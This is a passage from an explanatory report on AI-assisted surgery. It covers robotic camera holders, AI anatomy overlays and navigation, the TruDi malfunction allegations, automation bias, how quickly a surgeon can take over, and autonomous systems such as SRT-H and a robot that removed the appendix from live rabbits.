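Holding the laparoscope still is a good response to many faults besides a lost instrument. If a position sensor fails, a motionless laparoscope usually does no harm, and the surgeon can often continue with the last view. Letting the arm go limp would be worse because the laparoscope could drop onto tissue.

Locking is less safe if the arm is already in a bad position. A laparoscope pressing on the bowel when the brakes engage will keep pressing on it, and the light can make the tip hot enough to burn tissue. A locked arm also cannot move with the patient. If the patient coughs as the anaesthetic wears off, or if someone tilts the table, the abdominal wall moves while the laparoscope stays where it is.

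Maestro's second arm poses another risk because it may be holding back the liver or bowel. With its brakes on, it becomes a rigid mechanical retractor. Cadière and colleagues warned in their 2023 paper that mechanical retraction without feedback can seriously injure fragile organs. They saw no liver injuries among their ten patients, but they did not report a case in which a fault locked the arm.

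The team may also need to move the robot out of the way quickly, for example to start chest compressions in a cardiac arrest or to open the abdomen when there is severe bleeding. A brake that prevents all movement stops the robot but leaves it in the way.

Moon Surgical's FDA summaries do not include a manual release procedure. With any holder like this, someone must first support the laparoscope and detach it from the arm. If the second arm is holding a grasper, the surgeon has to open its jaws before pulling it out, because a closed grasper could tear the tissue it is holding. The team can then remove the instruments and move the robot away. Moon Surgical lists the newer Maestro at 290 kg in the June 2025 summary, also on Innolitics, so staff need to know how to move the cart without power. They also need to know which parts they can touch without contaminating the sterile area.

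The connection between the arm and the laparoscope must be strong enough for surgery but easy to undo in an emergency. Cadière, Himpens and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility and Safety Study of the Use of a New Robot (Maestro™)*, report that the magnet was too weak in their first operation and the laparoscope came off several times. A stronger magnet would prevent this but could make deliberate removal harder. According to the FDA summary, Levita bench-tested the strength of its holder and the force needed to detach the laparoscope.

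Levita's founder told Xtalks that after removing the robot, surgeons should be able to finish the operation with ordinary keyhole or open techniques. This should be easier with a camera holder than with a console robot, because the surgeon is already at the table with ordinary instruments, as long as someone can take over the camera. A second surgeon was present at all 50 operations that Cadière and colleagues reported in 2024, so we can learn little from them about how a surgeon working alone would manage.

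### Trials against human assistants

*Ergonomics in handheld and robot-assisted camera control* is a randomised trial of 30 abdominal operations at two Dutch hospitals. Three surgeons experienced with AutoLap used the robot to hold the camera in 15 operations and a human assistant in the other 15. The researchers photographed the team at set points and scored their posture from 1 to 7, where lower is better. The assistants averaged 2.55 with the robot and 3.69 without it. Their mental effort score was also much lower with the robot, at 28.9 instead of 53.3.

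The surgeons did not benefit in the same way. Their posture scores were 2.58 with the robot and 2.72 without it, and their mental effort was slightly higher with the robot (49.7 versus 43.2). Both differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers sized the trial to detect a change in posture, so it may have been too small to show a modest change in the surgeons' workload. They did not report operating time, camera corrections, lens cleaning or conversions (changes to another surgical method).

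The researchers reported that the robot could get in the way of the instruments, so they recommend placing the ports at least 8 to 10 cm apart. Its reach was also limited, so a surgeon freeing the bend of the colon near the spleen would have to stop and readjust the robot.

The same paper cites three earlier studies of robotic camera holders. Kavoussi and colleagues found fewer unintended camera movements with AESOP than with a human assistant, and Proske and colleagues reported good image quality and stability with a robotic holder. In a series of 1,033 operations with a joystick-controlled holder, Holländer and colleagues found that eight of nine surgeons preferred the robot to a human assistant. Although the series was large, only nine surgeons gave an opinion, and surgeons can prefer a device that makes no difference to patients.

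In a study published in 2017, Wijsman, Broeders and colleagues completed 64 of 66 operations with the AutoLap robot, which took about four minutes to set up. More than 90% of the image-based movements were accurate, according to MDedge's *Robotic guide hits the mark in abdominal surgeries*, which also notes that the maker sponsored the study. This accuracy is encouraging, but if an operation involved 50 such movements and 8% were inaccurate, the surgeon would still have to correct four of them.

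The early evidence on Maestro has no comparison group. In the 50 operations from 2022 and 2023, which include the first ten patients, Cadière and colleagues never had to switch to open surgery or add a team member. The operating surgeon was satisfied with the robot's help in 46 cases (92%). In one colon operation, the arms got in each other's way because the team had positioned the robot badly. The senior surgeon had performed more than 10,000 keyhole operations, and Moon Surgical's staff were there to help with the set-up. An ordinary hospital might therefore not do as well at first.

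*Emerging robotic platforms in gynecologic surgery* reports that in the study in which five surgeons used Maestro for 45 operations, set-up took 6.1 minutes on average and one operation was converted to conventional keyhole surgery with several ports. The two French comparisons by Azagury and colleagues, in which gastric bypasses were quicker with Maestro and gallbladder removals took the same time, had no conversions with or without the robot. Conversions were therefore too rare for these studies to show whether Maestro prevents them. Neither the French studies nor those by Cadière and colleagues counted camera corrections or lens cleanings, although better camera work is a main reason for buying the robot.

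*Clinical advantages of a new collaborative assistant robot (ANSUR surgical unit)*, a study of another assistant robot, found less bleeding, shorter hospital stays and fewer complications in emergency surgery when surgeons removed gallbladders with the robot. But patients were not randomised, and fewer of the robot group's gallbladder operations were emergencies, which may explain some of the difference. Results for appendix removal were similar with and without the robot, although the robot group had fewer complicated cases.

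Very little of this evidence concerns AI-based following. AutoLap follows instruments without machine learning, Cadière and colleagues do not mention a following mode, and the French comparisons do not show how much ScoPilot contributed. None of these studies was a randomized trial comparing machine-learned following with a human assistant.

*Image-based laparoscopic camera steering versus conventional steering* (Wijsman, Molenaar and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods with only four participants. *A learning robot for cognitive camera control in minimally invasive surgery* describes a system that learned from 20 experimental operations in which a person guided the camera. As the robot gained experience, the average duration fell from 1,704 seconds to 1,406 and then 1,197, and the share of poor camera guidance fell from 7.9% to 2.8%. These results are good evidence that a camera robot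 can improve with training data, but the experiment did not involve patients, and the figures compare the robot with its own earlier performance.

Moon Surgical's own registry is much larger, with a planned enrolment of about 600 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Maestro 1.1 Post-Market Registry*. It is observational, so it may reveal uncommon problems without showing what ScoPilot contributes. A randomised trial could measure that contribution by using Maestro in every operation but allowing ScoPilot in only half. The robot's second arm would then help equally in both groups, and researchers could compare how often the surgeon had to correct the camera by hand.

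## When AI advises through the image and the surgeon moves the instruments

With image guidance, the surgeon makes every movement by hand and can ignore the software at any moment. The software can still affect where the surgeon cuts, because surgeons cut where they believe it is safe, and image guidance is meant to influence that belief. If the display shows a duct or an instrument tip a few millimetres from its true position, even a skilful surgeon can make a steady cut in the wrong place.

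Gallbladder removal is a good example. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, 97% of which were caused mainly by a visual illusion. The surgeon typically mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, the small tube from the gallbladder that they need to cut. Software that identifies the cystic duct could therefore prevent injuries that better hand control would not.

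### Marking anatomy in live video

One form of image guidance colours or outlines anatomy in the video from the laparoscope. A neural network labels each pixel, for example as "gallbladder" or "unsafe to cut", and the computer draws the result over the video.

*Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes how Madani and colleagues built a model that marks safe ("Go") and unsafe ("No-Go") zones. They took ten images from each of 290 videos of gallbladder removals in American and European hospitals. Three expert surgeons marked the zones on these images, and a fourth reviewed their marks. The Go zone is close to the lower edge of the gallbladder, and the No-Go zone is deeper, towards the main ducts and vessels of the liver.

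Alignment is easy because the software draws its outline on the same image it has just analysed. The remaining mismatch comes from delay. In *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation*, Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds in a system for operations on the pituitary, a gland under the brain that surgeons reach through the nose. If camera movement shifts the picture by 300 pixels per second, the outline lags 15 to 30 pixels behind the anatomy.

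Errors in the marks are more serious. The software learns from surgeons' opinions, which differ. Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, compared outlines of the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary. On the Dice score, which runs from 0% for no overlap to 100% for identical outlines, two consultants agreed at 85.2% and trainees at 76.4%. The camera also shows only the surface, so the software can't rule out a duct hidden under inflamed fat.

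A model may also do worse in a new hospital. *Frontiers of Innovation and Clinical Application in Endoscopic Endonasal Transsphenoidal Surgery* lists different endoscopes, colour settings, bleeding, dirty lenses and surgical style among the reasons. Cosma and colleagues report that when researchers tested the Go/No-Go model on outside cases, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.70 to 0.58 for Go zones and from 0.83 to 0.80 for No-Go zones. The model found only 52% of the Go area in the outside test, so its overall accuracy of 92% would, on its own, give a hospital too favourable an impression. Accuracy was probably that high because most of each picture is background that is easy to classify.

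Small structures are particularly difficult to detect. Before the first operation, Khan and colleagues' pituitary model found 88% of the sella in test images but only 13.6% of the carotid arteries, which run beside it and carry blood to the brain. The team didn't have the model outline the arteries in the first operation, and added them later, after more training. A surgeon relying on such a weak model could make a fatal mistake by assuming there was no artery where none was outlined.

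### Showing an instrument on a scan

Navigation, the other form, shows the instrument's tip on a scan taken before the operation, usually CT or MRI, much as a satnav shows a car on a map. A tracking system uses cameras or a magnetic field to locate a sensor on the instrument.

The scan and the tracker use different coordinates, so the team must align them, a step called registration. A surgeon might touch several points on the patient's face that are also identifiable on the scan. The software then finds the rotation R and the shift t that best match the two sets of points, and uses them to convert every later reading:

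position on scan = R × position from tracker + t

These systems usually show their output as a cross on three views of the scan. Some instead draw a model of the anatomy over the camera picture. *Enhanced Surgeons*, a study of such displays for keyhole surgery, notes that users also have trouble judging depth with them.

A small registration error can be hard to spot. Suppose the alignment is perfect at the tip of the nose but rotated by 2 degrees. A surgeon who checked only the nose would see nothing wrong, but at a point 80 mm deeper, the cross would be 80 × tan(2°), or about 2.8 mm, from the true position.

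The sensor can also slip or the instrument can bend. The scan was taken earlier, so navigation does not account for tissue that has shifted during the operation, as Khan and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper.

### The TruDi reports

The best-known allegations about AI image guidance concern TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi would use machine learning. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

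Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compared reports to the FDA from before and after Acclarent added AI to TruDi. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in cases where TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Brain fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

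Both stroke patients sued in Texas. During Erin Ralph's sinus operation in June 2022, the surgeon used TruDi to confirm where the instruments were. Ralph claims that the system "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Donna Fernihough had a stroke in May 2023, on the day of a similar operation by the same surgeon. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent ignored the surgeon's warnings about unresolved problems and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. The surgeon had been a paid consultant to Acclarent and received more than $550,000 between 2014 and 2024. Reuters could not verify the allegations in either suit.

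Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI had caused any injury. Both suits were continuing in February 2026.

Integra is right that the reports cannot establish cause. The FDA warns that they often lack detail and that it sometimes receives several about the same incident. Reports rose from about three a year to about 25, but neither the reports nor Reuters gives the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would have stayed about the same. Publicity about a device can also prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored.

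Even if TruDi did show instruments in the wrong place, the AI may not have been the cause. Navigation systems calculated an instrument's position long before they had machine learning, and a poor registration could cause the same error. To determine the cause, investigators would need the software version, the registration data and a record of what was on the screen in each case.

The cause matters a great deal for the lawsuits but less for the claim of surgeon control. In Ralph's account, the surgeon had full manual control throughout, and the harm came from relying on incorrect position information.

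### How doctors respond to right and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to overlook what the machine fails to detect, despite evidence to the contrary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from an American surgeons' society, warns that surgeons could passively accept a wrong recommendation.

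Experiments with surgical overlays have mostly found that they help. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (2026), Sonoda, Abe and colleagues showed ten trainee surgeons ten-second clips of gallbladder removals and asked whether a proposed cut was safe. Each trainee saw half the cases with an overlay marking a zone that needs caution and half without. They answered correctly 58% of the time without the overlay and 90% with it.

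That is a big improvement, but the overlay showed the same guideline boundary that determined the right answer, so the experiment partly tested whether trainees could read the overlay. The researchers also excluded patients with moderate or severe inflammation, whose anatomy is hardest to recognise, and did not deliberately show trainees a wrong overlay.

In Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiment, 24 participants, from medical students to experts, outlined the sella on six images, then saw the AI's outline and could change their own. The average Dice score rose from 70.7% to 77.5%, with students gaining almost 13 points and experts about one. But students' outlines got worse in 22% of cases and experts' in 17%. In another offline experiment, cited by Cosma and colleagues, overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' responses, and reviewers judged 70% of the changes to be safer. The remaining changes,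 about 8% of all responses, were not judged safer.

The clearest numbers on deliberately wrong advice come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still rated only 45.5% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

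I would not expect the same percentages in an operating room.

 

Unlike a radiologist reading a fixed image, a surgeon can move the tissue and look again, but may have less time to think. Cosma and colleagues want future studies in live surgery to measure how surgeons recover from deliberately selected AI failures.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, endoscopists disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Of the answers they changed, 9% went from right to wrong even though the AI was right. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI. Simply telling surgeons to be more sceptical of AI could therefore reduce the benefit they get from it.

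Surgeons should also trust the software less when it gets worse, as it might when a lens gradually fogs. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which a diagnostic AI became less reliable while 48 participants were using it. Only six reported noticing the decline without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly about changes. The participants' average trust fell slightly, so some may have sensed a problem without identifying it.

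### Missing something in plain view

Even an accurate overlay can draw attention away from everything it doesn't mark. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews four surgical experiments on it, all older than the current AI overlays.

| Experiment | Participants and task | Unexpected object | Noticed with overlay | Noticed in comparison group |
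|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, 2013 | 32 surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope in a cadaver model | A screw or a displaced optic nerve | 1 of 15 | 12 of 17 with no overlay |
| Dixon and colleagues, later study | 50 surgeons and trainees did a similar task | A screw | 8 of 25 | 15 of 25 with guidance on a second monitor |
| Marcus and colleagues | 50 students and junior doctors looked for an aneurysm in a model head | A surgical clip | 10 of 30 | 9 of 10 with no guidance, 4 of 10 with guidance on a separate screen |
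| Hughes-Hallett and colleagues | 73 surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation | A swab at the edge of the picture | 12 of 49 | 7 of 24 with no overlay |

In the 2013 experiment, the overlay group steered more accurately than the other group but missed almost everything else. None of the 15 people with the overlay noticed the displaced optic nerve, a critical complication.

Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found no real difference between the groups, and they think this is because workload matters more than the overlay itself. Participants in the earlier studies had to manage tracking equipment while they operated, but those in this study only watched a video. Only 3 of the 39 participants asked to count instrument movements noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who had no such task. This explanation also fits the results from Marcus and colleagues, who found guidance on a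 separate screen about as distracting as most of the overlays.

The groups were small, and Hults and colleagues criticise the methods. Three of the studies used two unexpected objects, so anyone who spotted one might have started looking for others. The papers also did not always clearly define noticing. The effect in the 2013 study is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but its size in a real operation is unknown.

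### Designing a safer display

Khan and colleagues' 2026 pituitary system combines several precautions. It draws outlines instead of filled shapes so the tissue stays visible. The overlay is off until someone presses a foot pedal, and it appears on a second monitor, leaving the main picture unchanged. The team used it only to orient themselves just before opening the bone and the membrane beneath it.

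The system worked in six of eight operations, and a computer start-up fault prevented its use in the other two. The researchers saw no significant distraction of the surgeon and no complications related to the AI. The study had one surgical team and no comparison group, so it can show that the design is practical but not that it prevents errors.

Pressing a second pedal displays a confidence score, such as 92% for the sella. The software calculates it by averaging the model's predicted probabilities across the marked area. Khan and colleagues caution that the score does not directly measure accuracy. An average can also hide an uncertain edge, which may be where the surgeon intends to cut. *FASL-Seg* (2025), which describes another system for marking anatomy and instruments, reports plans to show confidence for each pixel, which would address this problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac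 Surgery and Surgical Training* points out that a probability with two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify.

The software could instead show nothing when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians making diagnostic and treatment decisions. Withholding inaccurate advice partly restored their accuracy, but the clinicians also missed more cases that needed attention. In surgery, a blank area could look like a safe one, so the display should show when the software has withheld its advice.

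Explanations of an AI's advice can also backfire. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly altered 30% of an AI's recommendations. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI could make its errors more persuasive.

The colours that AI systems use to mark the surgical image need to be chosen more carefully. In a Toronto trial of the Go/No-Go model, green marks the safe zone and red the unsafe one, according to BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. But Sonoda and colleagues use green for the zone that needs caution, so a surgeon who moved between the two systems could mistake a warning for permission. Cosma and colleagues advise against any "green-light" language that implies it is safe to cut.

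Surgeons could also commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent human and AI judgements, partly on the basis of data from 21 endoscopists who assessed 504 videos of bowel lesions. In the operating room, a surgeon could point out the duct before switching on the overlay, then stop and look again if the two don't match.

The basic check on navigation is to touch a visible bony landmark with the instrument and see whether the cross lands on the same point in the scan. The landmark should be close to the target, because a rotation error may not show up at the nose. The team should repeat the check if the patient or the tracking equipment moves. Near an artery, the team can also use a Doppler probe, which detects blood flow without relying on the scan or the registration. None of the experiments above measured how many errors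 these checks catch.

The Toronto trial should give better evidence on overlays in real operations. MedPath lists a planned enrollment of ten surgeons or fellows and 50 patients, with completion planned for July 2026. The main outcome is whether surgeons achieve the "critical view of safety", which means that before they cut, they have cleared the tissue and can see only two structures entering the gallbladder.

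Fifty patients are far too few to show whether overlays prevent bile duct injuries. Major injuries occur in roughly 0.15% to 0.36% of gallbladder removals, according to Cosma and colleagues. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.15%. None of the 39 reports that Cosma and colleagues examined on AI models for this operation showed a reduction in injuries.

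## Whether a surgeon can notice a failure and take over in time

A wrong mark on a display can't hurt anyone until the surgeon acts on it, but a robot that moves by itself may reach the patient's tissue while the surgeon is still working out what is happening.

### A time budget for takeover

To take over, a surgeon has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and operate the control. The machine then needs time to stop. The surgeon prevents the harm only if

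noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + stopping < distance to the tissue ÷ speed

A laparoscope moving at 20 mm per second towards a loop of bowel 30 mm away will reach it in 1.5 seconds. The times in this table are illustrative, and for simplicity the laparoscope keeps its full speed until it stops.

| Step | Alert surgeon | Surgeon who looks away for one second |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
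| Understanding | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Deciding | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Acting | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Machine stopping | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Total | 1.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Result | Stops 2 mm short of the bowel | Touches the bowel 0.9 s before it would have stopped |

Slowing the arm is the most effective remedy here. At 10 mm per second, the laparoscope takes three seconds to reach the bowel, which is enough time for even the distracted surgeon to take over. A brake that stopped the arm instantly would gain only a tenth of a second.

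Real arms can take longer than that to respond. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of the industrial arms later used to operate on live rabbits. An arm did nothing for 85 milliseconds after a command and then caught up gradually, with a time constant of 205 milliseconds. At a steady speed, that puts it about 0.29 seconds behind its commands. If the table used 0.29 seconds instead of 0.1, even the alert surgeon would be too late. These figures describe ordinary commands, and an emergency brake could be faster. But the same arms could move at up to 50 mm per second, and at that speed they would cover the 30 mm in 0.6 seconds.

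Some harms start too quickly for the surgeon to prevent them by stopping the robot. For example, an electrosurgical instrument touching the wrong tissue starts to burn it as soon as it fires. The surgeon therefore has to approve a step like that before the robot begins it.

Stopping the machine is also quicker than regaining manual control. In 20 trials with an industrial robot, reported in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), the operator took 3 to 10 seconds to go from stopping the robot to steering it by hand. A surgeon can usually wait that long if the camera has stopped, but the patient will bleed during the delay if the robot has just cut an artery.

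Researchers on self-driving cars make the same comparison. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* classifies failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. A silent failure triggers no alarm, so the driver has to notice it unaided. A surgical camera that smoothly follows the wrong instrument would also be a silent failure.

### What supervising does to attention

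*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor in a hand-over, but found that developers of automated surgical tasks rarely assess how well their systems hand over control. As a result, there is no good figure for how often surgeons notice a robot's error or how long they take to correct it.

The closest surgical evidence comes from an experiment in Leipzig. Fourteen medical students and newly qualified doctors milled away the bone behind the ear of an artificial skull, once unaided and once with a system that stopped the mill automatically at the edge of a safe zone. The researchers interrupted them to ask, among other things, how far the mill was from six structures they had to avoid. The automatic stop reduced the risk of injury but left the participants less aware of their situation. They also took longer, reported a higher workload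 and had less attention to spare for a simple second task. The researchers attributed most of these drawbacks to the way the system was built. The participants held the mill throughout, and someone who only watches could lose track more easily.

Surgeons can also miss things in plain view, as in the overlay experiments that Hults and colleagues reviewed. In those experiments, the unexpected objects appeared in the image participants were already studying, whereas a robot's fault may first appear outside the image.

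*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) used a driving task to study takeover on a da Vinci console. The team fitted the console with a steering wheel and pedals and recruited 15 licensed drivers. While the simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds, the drivers kept their heads out of the console and typed a text message. An alarm then sounded three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian, who in some runs was safely on the pavement. Surgical researchers could use the same design with a robot heading for an artery. For takeovers without an immediate hazard, the paper cites driving studies with times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, depending partly on what else the driver was doing. Even the fastest of these would be too slow in the bowel example.

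The best-known evidence on whether people notice failures that trigger no alarm comes from aviation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people flew a simple simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions and sometimes missed them. The routine's reliability was constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. Participants were substantially worse at catching the missed malfunctions when reliability was constant. A surgeon using instrument following is in a similar position, with both hands busy while a machine handles another task. If the machine behaves the same way for hours, the surgeon has little reason to keep checking it.

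Attention also declines with time. Electronics360's *Operators fail to find, correct automated vehicle mistakes* (2019) describes an experiment in which 60 people supervised a simulated, partly automated car and became worse at spotting the hazards it missed. Neither experiment involved surgeons, who are highly trained and know that a patient's life may depend on them, but surgeons may also see failures much less often than these volunteers did. If a camera made a dangerous error once in 200 operations, a surgeon who performed 100 a year would see one about every two years. Such long gaps are an argument for takeover drills.

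*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a related finding, that the more a machine does, the worse its operator performs when it fails. This is known as the lumberjack analogy, because taller trees fall harder. An operator who has been watching may first have to work out where everything is and what was about to happen, which an operator who has been steering already knows. Doing so lengthens the "understanding" step in the table.

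The evidence that manual skill fades is weaker. In a second Leipzig experiment, 21 medical students practised the ear operation with or without the automatic stop, which had no significant effect on the skills they acquired. *Automation in Surgery*, a survey of 213 German surgeons about image guidance, identified skill loss as a possible risk only for inexperienced surgeons. But a few practice sessions can't show what happens after years of relying on a machine, and surgeons may not notice their own decline. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes a better test, removing the guidance to see whether performance persists.

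### SRT-H and the pig gallbladders

The best-known recent example of supervised autonomy in surgery is the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H). Kim, Chen and colleagues, a team led from Johns Hopkins University, described it in *Science Robotics* in July 2025. They report that it completed its task on all eight pig gallbladders in the test without human intervention.

Medical Design Briefs mistakenly calls SRT-H "STAR" in an interview with the senior author, Axel Krieger. STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, is an older system that stitched pig intestines using markers on the tissue and a special camera. SRT-H runs on an ordinary da Vinci robot and needs no markers, though the team added cameras to its wrists.

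The robot's software has two levels. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a detailed summary of the paper, the upper level is a planner that every three seconds examines the five latest images from the main camera and produces a plain-English instruction for the next step, such as grabbing the gallbladder. It also checks whether something has gone slightly wrong and, if so, produces a correction such as "move right arm to the right". The lower level uses the camera images and either the instruction or the correction to generate roughly two seconds of arm movement.

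Because the two levels communicate in ordinary language, a person can replace the planner's instruction with a spoken one. The team used such corrections to improve the planner during training. According to the *SRT-H* project page, it also recorded people deliberately putting the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then recovering. The training data came from about 17 hours of recordings on 34 pig gallbladders. These recordings included the movements of the robot's arms as well as the surgical video that Krieger mentions.

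SRT-H carried out 17 steps of clipping and cutting the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. It did not remove the whole gallbladder, although some headlines said it did. People loaded the clips and changed the tools while it paused. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one video on the project page, the clip applier moves to clip both tubes at once, and the planner redirects it to a single tube. In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon but moved more smoothly.

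Eight successes out of eight is impressive for such a long sequence. If each of the 17 steps had a 99% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed only 84% of the time, so recovering from small errors matters a great deal. But eight attempts is a small number, and a robot that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a one in ten chance of succeeding in all eight.

The planner also chose the right correction only 70% of the time in tests of its predictions. On a removed organ, a wrong nudge delays the work by a few seconds and the planner can try again, but the same nudge might tear a living artery.

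The organs came from dead pigs, so there was no bleeding, breathing or fogged lens. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot handled changes to its starting position and the addition of a blood-like dye. The dye changed the colour of the tissue but, unlike real bleeding, didn't keep welling up and hiding the artery. The wrist cameras were also too bulky to fit through the ports used in keyhole surgery.

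ZME Science reports that a person can override the robot by voice or touchscreen. Nobody had to take over during the experiment, so it provides no evidence of how quickly or reliably an override works.

The robot's self-corrections may make supervision harder. Across the eight procedures, the robot began to go wrong roughly 48 times and recovered every time. A surgeon who saw this would reasonably learn to wait for the robot to correct itself. When it makes an error that it can't correct, the surgeon may wait through another three-second planning cycle before stepping in, which is twice the time available in the bowel example.

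### Operations on living animals

Krieger told Medical Design Briefs in November 2025 that live animals were the next step. STAR had already operated on living pigs, and another group had used a simulation-trained robot for three assisting tasks in a live animal. In September 2026, Yee and colleagues, a separate team in Seoul, reported that a robot had removed the appendix from live rabbits. It had learned from 849 recordings of surgeons using ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with sensors.

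The team tested the robot on four rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed control to the software and pressed a key to indicate which phase of the operation came next. The surgeon could take back control at any moment. The robot completed three of the four appendectomies, with 15 to 34 seconds of automatic control in each. In the other, the surgeon had handed over the left arm with its joints in an awkward position. A software guard stopped the arm before it could act, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

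The electrosurgical instrument could fire only if the software's request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and a separate operator interlock allowed it. These checks happened before the burn, so they didn't depend on anyone's reaction time. In the logs of the three completed operations, the jaws were closed whenever the instrument fired.

Before handing control to the robot, the surgeon compared six readings of the instruments' positions with the range in the training recordings. In two of the three successful operations, only four of the six readings were within that range. Three successes on one day can't show how far outside the range the readings can safely be.

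Other 2026 work should make such robots easier to train or more useful. *SurgVIL* (2026) trains robots from openly available surgical videos, which are far more plentiful than recordings of robot arms. Yee and colleagues put the error of this kind of video-based tracking at 6 to 12 mm, which is large when working near a bile duct. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system closer to the robotic cameras that hospitals can already buy. The system recognises the stage of an operation and adjusts the view to suit it, and it provided the view throughout complete soft-tissue operations in living bodies. Compared with human assistance, it was associated with a lower workload and a consistently better view. A lower workload could leave the surgeon more attention for catching errors, though people do not always use spare attention to monitor a machine that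 seems to be working.

Neither SRT-H nor the Seoul robot had operated on a patient in these reports.

### Warning the surgeon earlier

If people are poor at noticing rare failures, the robot could detect more of them. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which a person decides when to intervene and so must watch constantly and predict what the robot will do next. It tests an alternative in which the robot estimates its own uncertainty and requests help when that uncertainty is high. The tests used a research version of the da Vinci with real human interventions, whereas earlier work had mainly used simulated supervisors. The SRT-H team is also considering uncertainty estimates.

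*Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels, with software that predicts when an attempt is about to fail. In simulation, the software caught at least 99.3% of failures, typically 20 to 27 control steps ahead. At the Seoul robot's rate of five steps per second, that would be four or five seconds, which is ample time, judging by the bowel example.

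The software did worse on a physical model of the vessels. The predicted risk rose before failures, but it also rose during successful attempts and often crossed the 50% threshold for a warning. False warnings matter more when failures are rare. Suppose one attempt in 100 fails, and the software gives a warning in every failed attempt but also in 20% of successful ones. About 21 attempts in 100 would then trigger a warning, and only one of those would fail. Most surgeons would soon start to ignore the warnings.

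The robot could respond to the warning by pulling the wire back itself, which would remove the human delay. The paper reports an attempt to trigger retraction when the risk stayed high, but cautions that this doesn't show that automatic retraction is safe. For now, it recommends that an operator arm and supervise the system.

### The case for the surgeon's veto

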